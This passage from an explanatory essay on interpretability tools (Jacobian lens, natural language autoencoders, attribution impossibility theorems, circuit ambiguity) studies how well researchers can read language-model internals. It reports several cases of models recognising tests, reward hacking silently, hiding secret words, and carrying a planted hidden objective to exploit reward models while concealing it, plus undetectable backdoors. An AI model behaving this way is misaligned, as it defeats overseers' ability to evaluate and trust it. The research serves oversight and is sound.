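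J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of rates of change with an entry for every pair of a middle-layer number and a final-layer number. E stands for the average over token positions and a thousand sample texts. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by this averaged table and then apply the model's own last step:

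word scores = softmax( W × norm( J(ℓ) × h ) )

The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1.

The averaging removes whatever is specific to one text. If "spider" tops the list, activations like this one tend, across many texts, to make the model write "spider" at some point, though not necessarily right away. The list contains no claim about spiders. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it wrote only the answer, 49, but 21 reached the top of the list first, followed by 42 in later layers and 49 only near the end.

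A list like that might reflect something the model doesn't use, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing the activations would change the model's answer. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. They then measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the middle step produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

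The model seems to identify the animal before the answer, since swapping the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already contains some "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly.

The lens covers a small part of the model's internal activity. About 25 words are active at a time, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, a measure of how much the activations differ from one case to another. That small part matters a great deal for some purposes. The researchers split the model's activation pattern for a concept into the part that the lens can express, with a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. When the model had to name something it was thinking of, swapping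 the small part put the new item among its top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder.

Other computations bypass these words. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it named the language as French, and its example of an author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it, too, ran automatically and never showed up in the lens. One worrying case would be a language model that automatically gave lower scores to people with certain surnames.

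The lens has several other limits. It can only produce single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two words that the reader has to combine. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network, perhaps because nothing there is ready to put into words or because the lens fails there, and some lists make no sense even in the middle layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the first limit by scoring whole phrases against an activation, and tests whether the ranking changes when a different activation is substituted.

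Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that many of the 25 words overlap in meaning, so the model may be holding far fewer than 25 ideas. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the network that adds modulo 113, tried the method on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Some results held up, including those on multilingual prompts, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of his team's errors or because the model was weaker. On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. He suspects his questions were too easy, but the best evidence for the lens has not been reproduced on that model.

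Nanda is nevertheless convinced that the lens accesses a kind of working memory. He expects it to miss things and to have "many false positives", and would use it more to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour than to confirm them. The lens also takes little data or computing time to build. His team built a working version from 25 short texts, and a rougher one for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight graphics processors.

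### Natural language autoencoders

A ranked list of words is still some way from an explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get whole sentences by training two adapted copies of a model to work as a pair:

1. Run a text through the original model and record the activation *h* at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
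2. Feed *h* to the first copy, the activation verbalizer, in place of a word. It writes a description *z* of four or five short passages.
3. Give only *z* to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Adjust both copies to make ĥ closer to *h*, and repeat with other activations.

The loss is the average squared distance between the two:

L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ]

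The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, which gives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. This training does not change the original model.

The loss doesn't require *z* to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text turned to gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries in which Claude guessed what a language model would be attending to at a given point in a text. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. So the descriptions sound like an account of a model's thoughts partly because the verbalizer was first trained on summaries written that way.

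The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations does not survive the trip through words.

The score measures how much of the variance in the activations a description captures, not whether 60 to 80 per cent of its statements are true, and the part it misses may still be important. Suppose activations consisted of just two numbers, the first with a variance of 9 and the second with a variance of 1. A description that captured the first perfectly and ignored the second would score 0.9. If the second number determined whether to refuse a loan, the description would omit what the applicant wanted to know.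 This is a realistic worry, because the words in the Jacobian lens have a large influence but account for less than a tenth of the variance. The score also covers only one layer, and the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a long document is impractical.

The descriptions have nonetheless led to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the model had written any. In one case, they did so before the user had mentioned vodka, the only plausible cue for Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

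### Does the model register that it is being tested?

Developers test models before release, and a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. Some models write that they suspect a test, but a model could also recognise one without mentioning it. To look for this in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and used the verbalizer to describe the activations at those tokens. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

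More than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. In a comparison set of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, 2 (4 per cent) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Two out of 50 is a small count that a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 14 per cent could easily produce, so a rate above 5 per cent doesn't clearly distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. The researchers' other two tests are more persuasive. When they pushed the model's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they pushed the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of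 the differences were small enough to be noise.

The results show that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but it is harder to say whether it is a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or a benchmark's format would have responded to all three tests just as such a belief would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that the percentages are not calibrated. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the verbalizer detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing.

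### Useful descriptions full of false details

Checking descriptions against the original text shows that many of their claims about it are false, which researchers call confabulation. For a text about Korean historical records, one description wrongly stated that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle. This mistake is typical in that the theme was right but the detail was invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, even as the reconstructions improved.

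Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), an independent group, got a worse result in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They trained autoencoders for three open models by the same method, and confabulation rose along with reconstruction quality. They also examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Another language model was given each description without the text and chose the text's real continuation from ten candidates. They separately checked every claim in the description against the text.

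| Model described | Real continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One of their examples shows how both columns can be so high. A text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description offered three different real names, all wrong, but a reader could still tell that the text was about somebody's real name. The right-hand column probably overstates the problem, because "unsupported" covers anything the text doesn't state or imply, which might include correct remarks about the model's own processing. Even so, no single sentence in these descriptions is very reliable.

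In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded claims a judge could verify and penalised false ones. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also found that longer training made the descriptions worse at some tasks, such as mentioning the method behind a calculation, because information that helps a person doesn't always help the reconstructor.

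Bazzani and Mossing also tried a version of the hint experiment. A small Qwen model answered a question wrongly after seeing a misleading mark beside one option, and a judge had to decide from the verbalizer's description whether the mark had caused the error. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suspect that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. That would be a serious gap, because an applicant who asks why a system rejected her usually wants to know what would have changed the decision.

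### One opaque model explaining another

A verbalizer is itself a large neural network, and nobody can follow how it gets from an activation to a sentence, so using one may leave us with two opaque models instead of one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they can't tell which part of an activation led to which statement. The verbalizer may also make inferences and describe something that isn't in the activation.

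Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a state, not that it correctly describes what the state does. A description might say that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second half, which is the actual explanation, could then be false without reducing the training reward.

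Defenders of the method can point to three kinds of check, of which reconstruction is the weakest. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about that particular activation, which can't be said of a typical self-explanation. The information also seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstructions only slightly worse. These changes should have done much more damage if the two copies were using a private code. But as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) stresses, a good reconstruction doesn't establish that each claim in the description is true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy, and the researchers tested only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

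Editing a description goes further by testing whether the change affects the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", where the verbalizer described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When the edit worked, which was only about half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Some of the lines were garbled.

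In a second experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but hinted that even ones would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. This is better evidence than the couplet because the edit didn't contain the answer, but it still leaves some doubt about the original description. Adding "even numbers are penalised" to a model's activations might change its choice regardless of what was there before, much as adding the sentence to the prompt would. Šekrst and Geld similarly argue that the experiment links the state to the choice without showing that the state is a belief. Each edit also tests only one claim at one token.

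Independent checks provide the best support for a verbalizer's explanations, where such checks exist. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without comment. According to the verbalizer, the model had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph, which doesn't involve the verbalizer, showed the same thing. The faulty training data behind the Russian replies could also be inspected directly. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They could check their results against the known words, and they recovered the right one in most cases. In a harder test of the same general kind, Anthropic's autoencoder helped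 expose a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model.

Šekrst and Geld reply that such confirmation is easiest to get in the cases where it matters least. If a released model had a secret aim or an unspoken suspicion, researchers would have no known answer to check a verbalizer's output against. That is true, but an opaque instrument can still be trusted if it gives correct results on known cases. Verbalizers have so far had a mixed record on such cases. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than one might hope. Nanda notes that the Jacobian lens and the autoencoder both depend on how the model represents words, so they could make some of the same mistakes.

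For now, these descriptions are best used as leads. Suppose a lender has a language model read loan applications, and it refuses one with the written reason "insufficient income". The lens shows "divorce" near the top of its list, and the verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly include marital status. This doesn't prove that the applicant's divorce counted against her, but an expert can test whether it did by removing the divorce from the application and running it again, or by suppressing the concept inside the model. If the model then approves the loan, the changed decision is the evidence that the divorce mattered. The descriptions helped the expert choose what to test from thousands of possibilities.

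These methods would help less with the lender's network, which takes in 200 facts and outputs a single score, such as 0.41. The Jacobian lens needs a model with a vocabulary, and the autoencoder starts from copies of a model that can already write. The lender's network has no vocabulary and can't write, so someone would have to build a translator for its activations from scratch, without any text from the network to work from.

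## Are there limits that no after-the-fact tool can pass?

Nobody has proved that a trained network must stay opaque. Researchers have proved that some popular tools, however carefully built, cannot reliably answer some questions about a network, and that some searches inside a network can take impossibly long. They have also argued that any explanation simple enough to follow must be false, which would be a much wider limit if true.

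### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, gives the best-known version of that argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She defines an explanation as a second model that reproduces most of the original's behaviour. She argues that if the second model matched the original completely, nobody would need the original, which would itself have been interpretable. So if the original is a black box, any explanation that people can follow must be wrong somewhere. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A reader who doesn't know which cases are wrong can't trust the explanation for any of them.

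This is a good argument against offering a small model as a complete stand-in for a large one, but it doesn't rule out every short explanation. A statement can leave out most of a model and still be true. For example, "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" may be exactly true, even though it describes very little of what a lender's network does.

Rudin concedes that some models were interpretable anyway, and these can include models that look like black boxes. The network that adds modulo 113 looked like one until researchers found a short and nearly complete description of it. Her argument applies only to networks that have no short, faithful description, and researchers can find out which networks those are only by trying to describe them.

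Rudin's example about race is more worrying than her general argument. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the American data she used, an explanation model could predict the scores fairly well with the rule "this person is high-risk because they are black", even though that reason would be false. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Close agreement between outputs is therefore poor evidence that an explanation gives the model's real reasons.

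The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out the objection as an argument with three premises:

- The explanation computes a different function from the original model.
- Its outputs sometimes differ from the original's.
- An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.

Fleisher rejects the third. Students who learn Newton's mechanics come to understand why objects fall, although the theory is strictly false. He thinks a tool like LIME can work the same way, as a simplified model of an AI model. LIME once revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. That discovery was useful even though the classifier did not compute LIME's formula.

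The comparison with physics shows that a simplification can be harmless, but not that any particular one is. In *SIDEs*, Emily Sullivan (2024), also a philosopher, uses the example of the ideal gas law, which treats gas particles as if they never interacted. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions hardly affect the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature, so leaving them out makes it easier to see what does. At high pressure the interactions matter, so physicists use a different law.

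Her second case is a 2021 nitrogen pollution model from RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption.

Sullivan borrows from the philosophy of science the view that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the thing it explains. One test she derives from this is to remove the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the model still makes the same decision. Another is to check whether the explanation and the model agree on every input. LIME and SHAP fail the second test, since the best method in one comparison agreed with the model only about 85 per cent of the time. Sullivan knew of no experiment that ran the first test properly,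 but other researchers had built models for which both tools hid the most important feature. She accepts that simplified explanations can be legitimate but concludes that the leading tools often fall short of this standard.

Whether an omission does harm also depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose an explanation of a refused loan lists income and debt but leaves out a small effect of postcode. The omission may not matter to an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan next year, but if she suspects discrimination, the postcode could be the only part she needed. Unlike physicists, who know roughly where the gas law breaks down, a rejected applicant doesn't know where her explanation does.

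### A theorem about feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more precise limit. It applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores, like Shapley values, always add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline:

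φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[ f(X) ]

When a model just adds up one function of income, one of age and so on, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if that feature's function were the entire model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and people often cite such properties as reasons to trust them.

Now suppose someone uses an attribution score to answer a simple question: would this applicant's score go up or down if she earned slightly more? Let *a* be the chance of answering correctly when the truth is "up", for whichever model makes the method do worst. Let *b* be the same for "down". Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

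a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "up" gives 1 + 0, so both total 1. Without further assumptions about the model, the attribution isn't guaranteed to do better.

Three invented models that consider only income show why. The applicant earns £30,000 and the baseline is an income of zero.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 (baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
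| £25,000 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| £30,000 (applicant) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| £35,000 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Attribution to income | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline score. A and B therefore get the same attribution, although a pay rise would help her with A and hurt her with B. A and C behave identically for anyone whose income is close to hers, yet their attributions have opposite signs.

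The proof generalises this trick to any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution score. If the model is flexible enough, its outputs far from the applicant can be chosen so that the sum equals that score. Adding features that have no effect on the output doesn't help, because a complete and linear method gives them zero and assigns the whole attribution to income. So two models can differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about and still have the same attribution, as the two lenders with identical Shapley values did on a small scale. Ordinary neural networks are easily flexible enough for the proof to apply, and the baseline only has to include some cases away from the applicant.

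People do draw the conclusions that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measure of patients' survival. But a value near zero is compatible with a large effect. Income, too, would have scored zero if Model A had given 0.40 at the baseline.

The theorem describes the worst case, so attributions might still work well on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight standard datasets, five of tables (including credit approvals) and three of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used attributions to judge whether a feature should go up or down to raise the output, and whether small changes to it mattered much at all. They compared these judgments with the true answers, which they found by varying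 one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

Some methods and questions escape the theorem:

- If the model is itself a weighted sum, most attribution methods describe it correctly.
- The gradient correctly shows whether a sufficiently small change in a feature would affect the output.
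- Running the model enough times can settle any question about how it behaves near a given case, provided that its output can't change too abruptly.

Bilodeau and colleagues quantify the last of these. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in a feature can change the output by 1 per cent. For one feature, their formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting this effect after five random trials, with no false alarms. For ten features that vary together, detecting it takes roughly 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially as features are added. The lender's expert could therefore test a few suspect facts thoroughly, but not all 200 in combination.

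The theorem also doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations, because each one reports what the model did when somebody ran it. It counts against reading attribution scores as predictions of what would happen if something changed, but it gives no reason to think such predictions are impossible.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Tools that look inside a network have a different problem: more than one account of its inner workings can pass the same test. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network. If we recast it as a model for deciding loans, its inputs are whether an applicant has missed a payment and whether she lives in a certain postcode. The network has six parts, each on or off, and its output is a refusal if an odd number are on.

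| Part | On when |
|---|---|
| 1 | she has missed a payment |
| 2 and 3 | she lives in the postcode |
| 4 and 5 | exactly one of the two facts is true |
| 6 | never |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, and so do 4 and 5, so the network refuses exactly those people who have missed a payment. Part 1 alone gives the same answer as the whole network for every possible applicant, and so do parts 2 and 4 together. If an applicant lives in the postcode and has missed a payment, part 2 is on and part 4 is off, so the total is one and the network refuses her. If she lives there and hasn't missed a payment, both parts are on and the network approves her.

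An investigator who found the first circuit would report that postcode plays no role in the decision. One who found the second would report that the network looks up the postcode and then corrects for it. Both circuits match the network perfectly, and neither would if any of its parts were removed. There are five such circuits, and no part appears in all of them. Deleting parts from the full network doesn't help choose among them either, because removing any one of parts 1 to 5 changes some of the network's answers.

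Real networks can be just as ambiguous. In 2025, researchers trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit often had several interpretations. Starting with a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network did not settle which explanation was right, because more than one algorithm fitted. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván found similar oddities in a widely used set of tests. Some circuits that pass every test contain smaller circuits that also pass, and some circuits that fail the completeness test pass it when a part is removed.

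A match between a circuit's outputs and the model's is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Still, two different circuits can both be real. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has two internal routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". Researchers can also test more than whether the outputs match, as they did when they swapped the model's representation of Texas for that of California. Far fewer explanations can predict the results of many such interventions, but nobody has shown that only one would remain for a large model.

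### The cost of finding the best circuit

One way to choose between circuits is to prefer the smallest, which is also the easiest to read. But even a network with 300 neurons has more subsets of neurons than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a method could find the smallest circuit without trying every subset.

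They proved that many versions of the task are NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network could therefore be used to quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists think none exists. Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty. Settling for a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest doesn't help either, under any of the five kinds of approximation they considered.

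Tools that look at the inputs instead face the same obstacle. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) showed that it is infeasible in general to find, even approximately, the smallest set of input facts that would probably fix the decision whatever the other facts were.

These are results about the worst case, and much depends on what counts as a small enough circuit. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards, which the toy lender can illustrate:

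| Standard | What it requires of a circuit that matches the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular part breaks it | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any part or group of parts breaks it | parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit matches the model | part 1 |

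The weakest standard is easy to meet. The full network gives the right answer and an empty one doesn't, so if an investigator removes the parts in some order, at least one removal must change the answer from right to wrong. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a removal in about ten tests for a network with a thousand parts. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this kind of search is fast for any single input, and they think this explains why practical methods often find something interesting but not minimal. But the standard rules out little, since even the whole network meets it in the toy lender example.

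Checking one circuit on one input is much easier than finding the best circuit. Adolfi and colleagues found that finding a circuit that matches the model on every possible input belongs to an even harder class of problems. This helps explain why a circuit may pass its tests and then fail on new data.

Hadad and colleagues have made some progress on that problem. They run a circuit alongside the full network on the same input and use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other across a continuous range of inputs. On standard image networks, the circuits they found came with this guarantee, while tiny changes to the input broke circuits from methods that test only samples. The guarantee covers only the chosen range, and other circuits may meet it too.

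The hardness results matter less to a rejected applicant than they might seem to, because she doesn't need the smallest possible circuit. A circuit of 250 neurons would serve her as well as one of 200 if it correctly showed whether her postcode affected the decision. The results are a stronger objection to any promise of a general method for finding the simplest explanation of any network.

Deliberate concealment may set a firmer limit. Cryptographers proved in 2022 that, for some kinds of model and under standard assumptions, whoever trains the model can hide behaviour in it that no practical test will detect, even one with full access to the weights.

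### Is opacity in the model or in the audience?

Each of these limits applies to someone in a particular position, such as a user who has only the attribution scores or an investigator with finite computing time. This bears on the older philosophical question of whether opacity is a property of a model, like its number of weights, or a relation between the model and the people trying to understand it.

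Humphreys took the second view in 2009. On his definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person doesn't then know everything relevant about it. It is essentially opaque to them if they could never know all this, given the kind of creature they are. Fleisher similarly calls a model transparent to a given person if that person can understand it well enough. Carlos Zednik adds that whether a model is a black box depends on whether somebody wants to know where, how, what or why, as *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) summarises his view. For example, the lender's expert could show where the postcode enters the network but not explain why the applicant got 0.41.

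Doboszewski and Elder call opacity "perspectival" only when it affects some users and not others. They contrast it with opacity from sheer complexity, which affects everyone equally, though "everyone" here means everyone at present. Boge's opacity about what a network has learned is perhaps the best candidate for a property of the model itself, because training produces weights without any account of what they stand for. Even so, this opacity also depends on what people know, and they might later find the missing account, as they did for the network that adds modulo 113.

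The relational view seems right, and it doesn't make opacity a matter of opinion. Whether a box is too heavy to lift depends on its weight as well as on who is lifting it. Similarly, a network's size and how it spreads a computation over its parts are facts about the network, and they determine how much work any audience would have to do to understand it.

"Natural" can then mean two things. It can mean that the opacity came from training on data instead of from human design, which is a permanent fact about the model. It can also suggest that the opacity is part of the model's nature and can't be removed, which is close to what Humphreys means by "essential". Chesterman's evidence supports the first meaning. AlphaGo's programmers could not explain its strategies in 2016, but this does not show that nobody ever could. The hardness results don't establish the second meaning either, because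 they concern the worst network of a given kind, not every network.

Anyone who calls a model opaque should therefore specify when and to whom. A judge hearing a case this year has to rely on what experts can explain now. If the lender keeps the weights and the application, a better tool might explain the same refusal in five years. A network that only other AI systems could understand would still be opaque to the applicant.

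### Right about the model, wrong about the world

Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a highly accurate model wouldn't show how the world works. In their account, a scientist checks that the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happened, and checks that the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither check compares the model's workings with the workings of the thing it predicts, so making the checks stricter doesn't help.

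Suppose an expert proves, by reading the circuit, that the lender's network gives lower scores to people who have moved house three times in five years, and that such people do default more often. Moving might cause the defaults, or losing a job might cause both. The network would make the same accurate predictions in either case, and the expert's account of it would be equally faithful. If job loss is the cause, someone who stayed put to improve her score would be no more likely to repay.

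Philosophers disagree about how much a model's opacity matters for learning about the world. In earlier work, Sullivan argues that scientists gain more from reducing "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting a model to its subject matter, than from opening up the model. Critics reply that scientists can't fully explain a phenomenon with a model they don't understand. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares such models to the highly simplified toy models of science, which can be useful without resembling what they describe. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) shows that philosophers are still debating that comparison.

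The applicant could still learn from a faithful explanation that the network marked her down for moving house. But the lender would have to study borrowers to find out whether moving house makes people worse at repaying loans.

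## How do the tools fare when the right answer is known?

Explanation tools find some of the faults that researchers plant in models, but they miss many. Their successes have often depended on help that an outside investigator might not have. Questioning the model skilfully has often worked better than looking inside it.

Researchers plant faults in models so that they have a known answer to check the tools against. With an ordinary model, they don't have one. If a tool reports that the lender's network relies on postcodes, nobody has a list of what the network actually relies on to compare this with. In a planted-fault test, researchers train a model to have a particular fault and confirm that it does. They then give it to people or AI agents who don't know what the fault is, and see whether the tools help them find it. Planting the fault changes the model, but this happens before the test,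 so the tools are still used on a finished model without changing it.

### Shortcuts in medical images

A network can learn a shortcut, a clue that predicts the right answer in its training data but has no real connection with the task. For example, one network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner that took the X-ray. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanation tools would alert a user who didn't know that a shortcut existed.

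Researchers trained networks to classify hand X-rays by the patient's stage of development, knee X-rays by arthritis, and photographs of dogs by breed. In some networks they planted a shortcut by linking a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one category. For example, they pasted the tag onto every training X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85 per cent of them into the linked category, and as normal only if it moved less than 10 per cent.

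The researchers then made saliency maps with four methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and scored their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. A score of 1 means identical, and two unrelated images score close to 0. For tagged hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so someone who already suspected the tag would have seen it highlighted. But maps from a normal network, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On dog photographs the two ranges overlapped, at 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty network and 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal one. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

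A user who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at images without one. On untagged hand X-rays, the faulty and normal networks' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. They still conclude that a user would get no warning from the maps. A user with only the faulty network has no normal one to compare it with, and its maps can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

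They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
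|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the faulty network 3 instead of 4, so the explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject it. The training images lowered the normal network's rating just as much, which suggests they made people more cautious in general. Only people who were both warned and given TCAV tended to reject the faulty network. TCAV measures how much a concept, such as stripes, affects a prediction, but the user has to name the concept first.

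So the tools worked best for people who already knew what to look for. The lender's expert, who suspects the postcode, is in that position. An expert who suspected nothing, or the wrong thing, would probably get much less help.

### A language model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a subtler fault. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model whose scores determine which answers training encourages. Reward models have blind spots, and Marks's team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit them while hiding that it did so.

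According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the planting began with training on made-up documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal its reasons.

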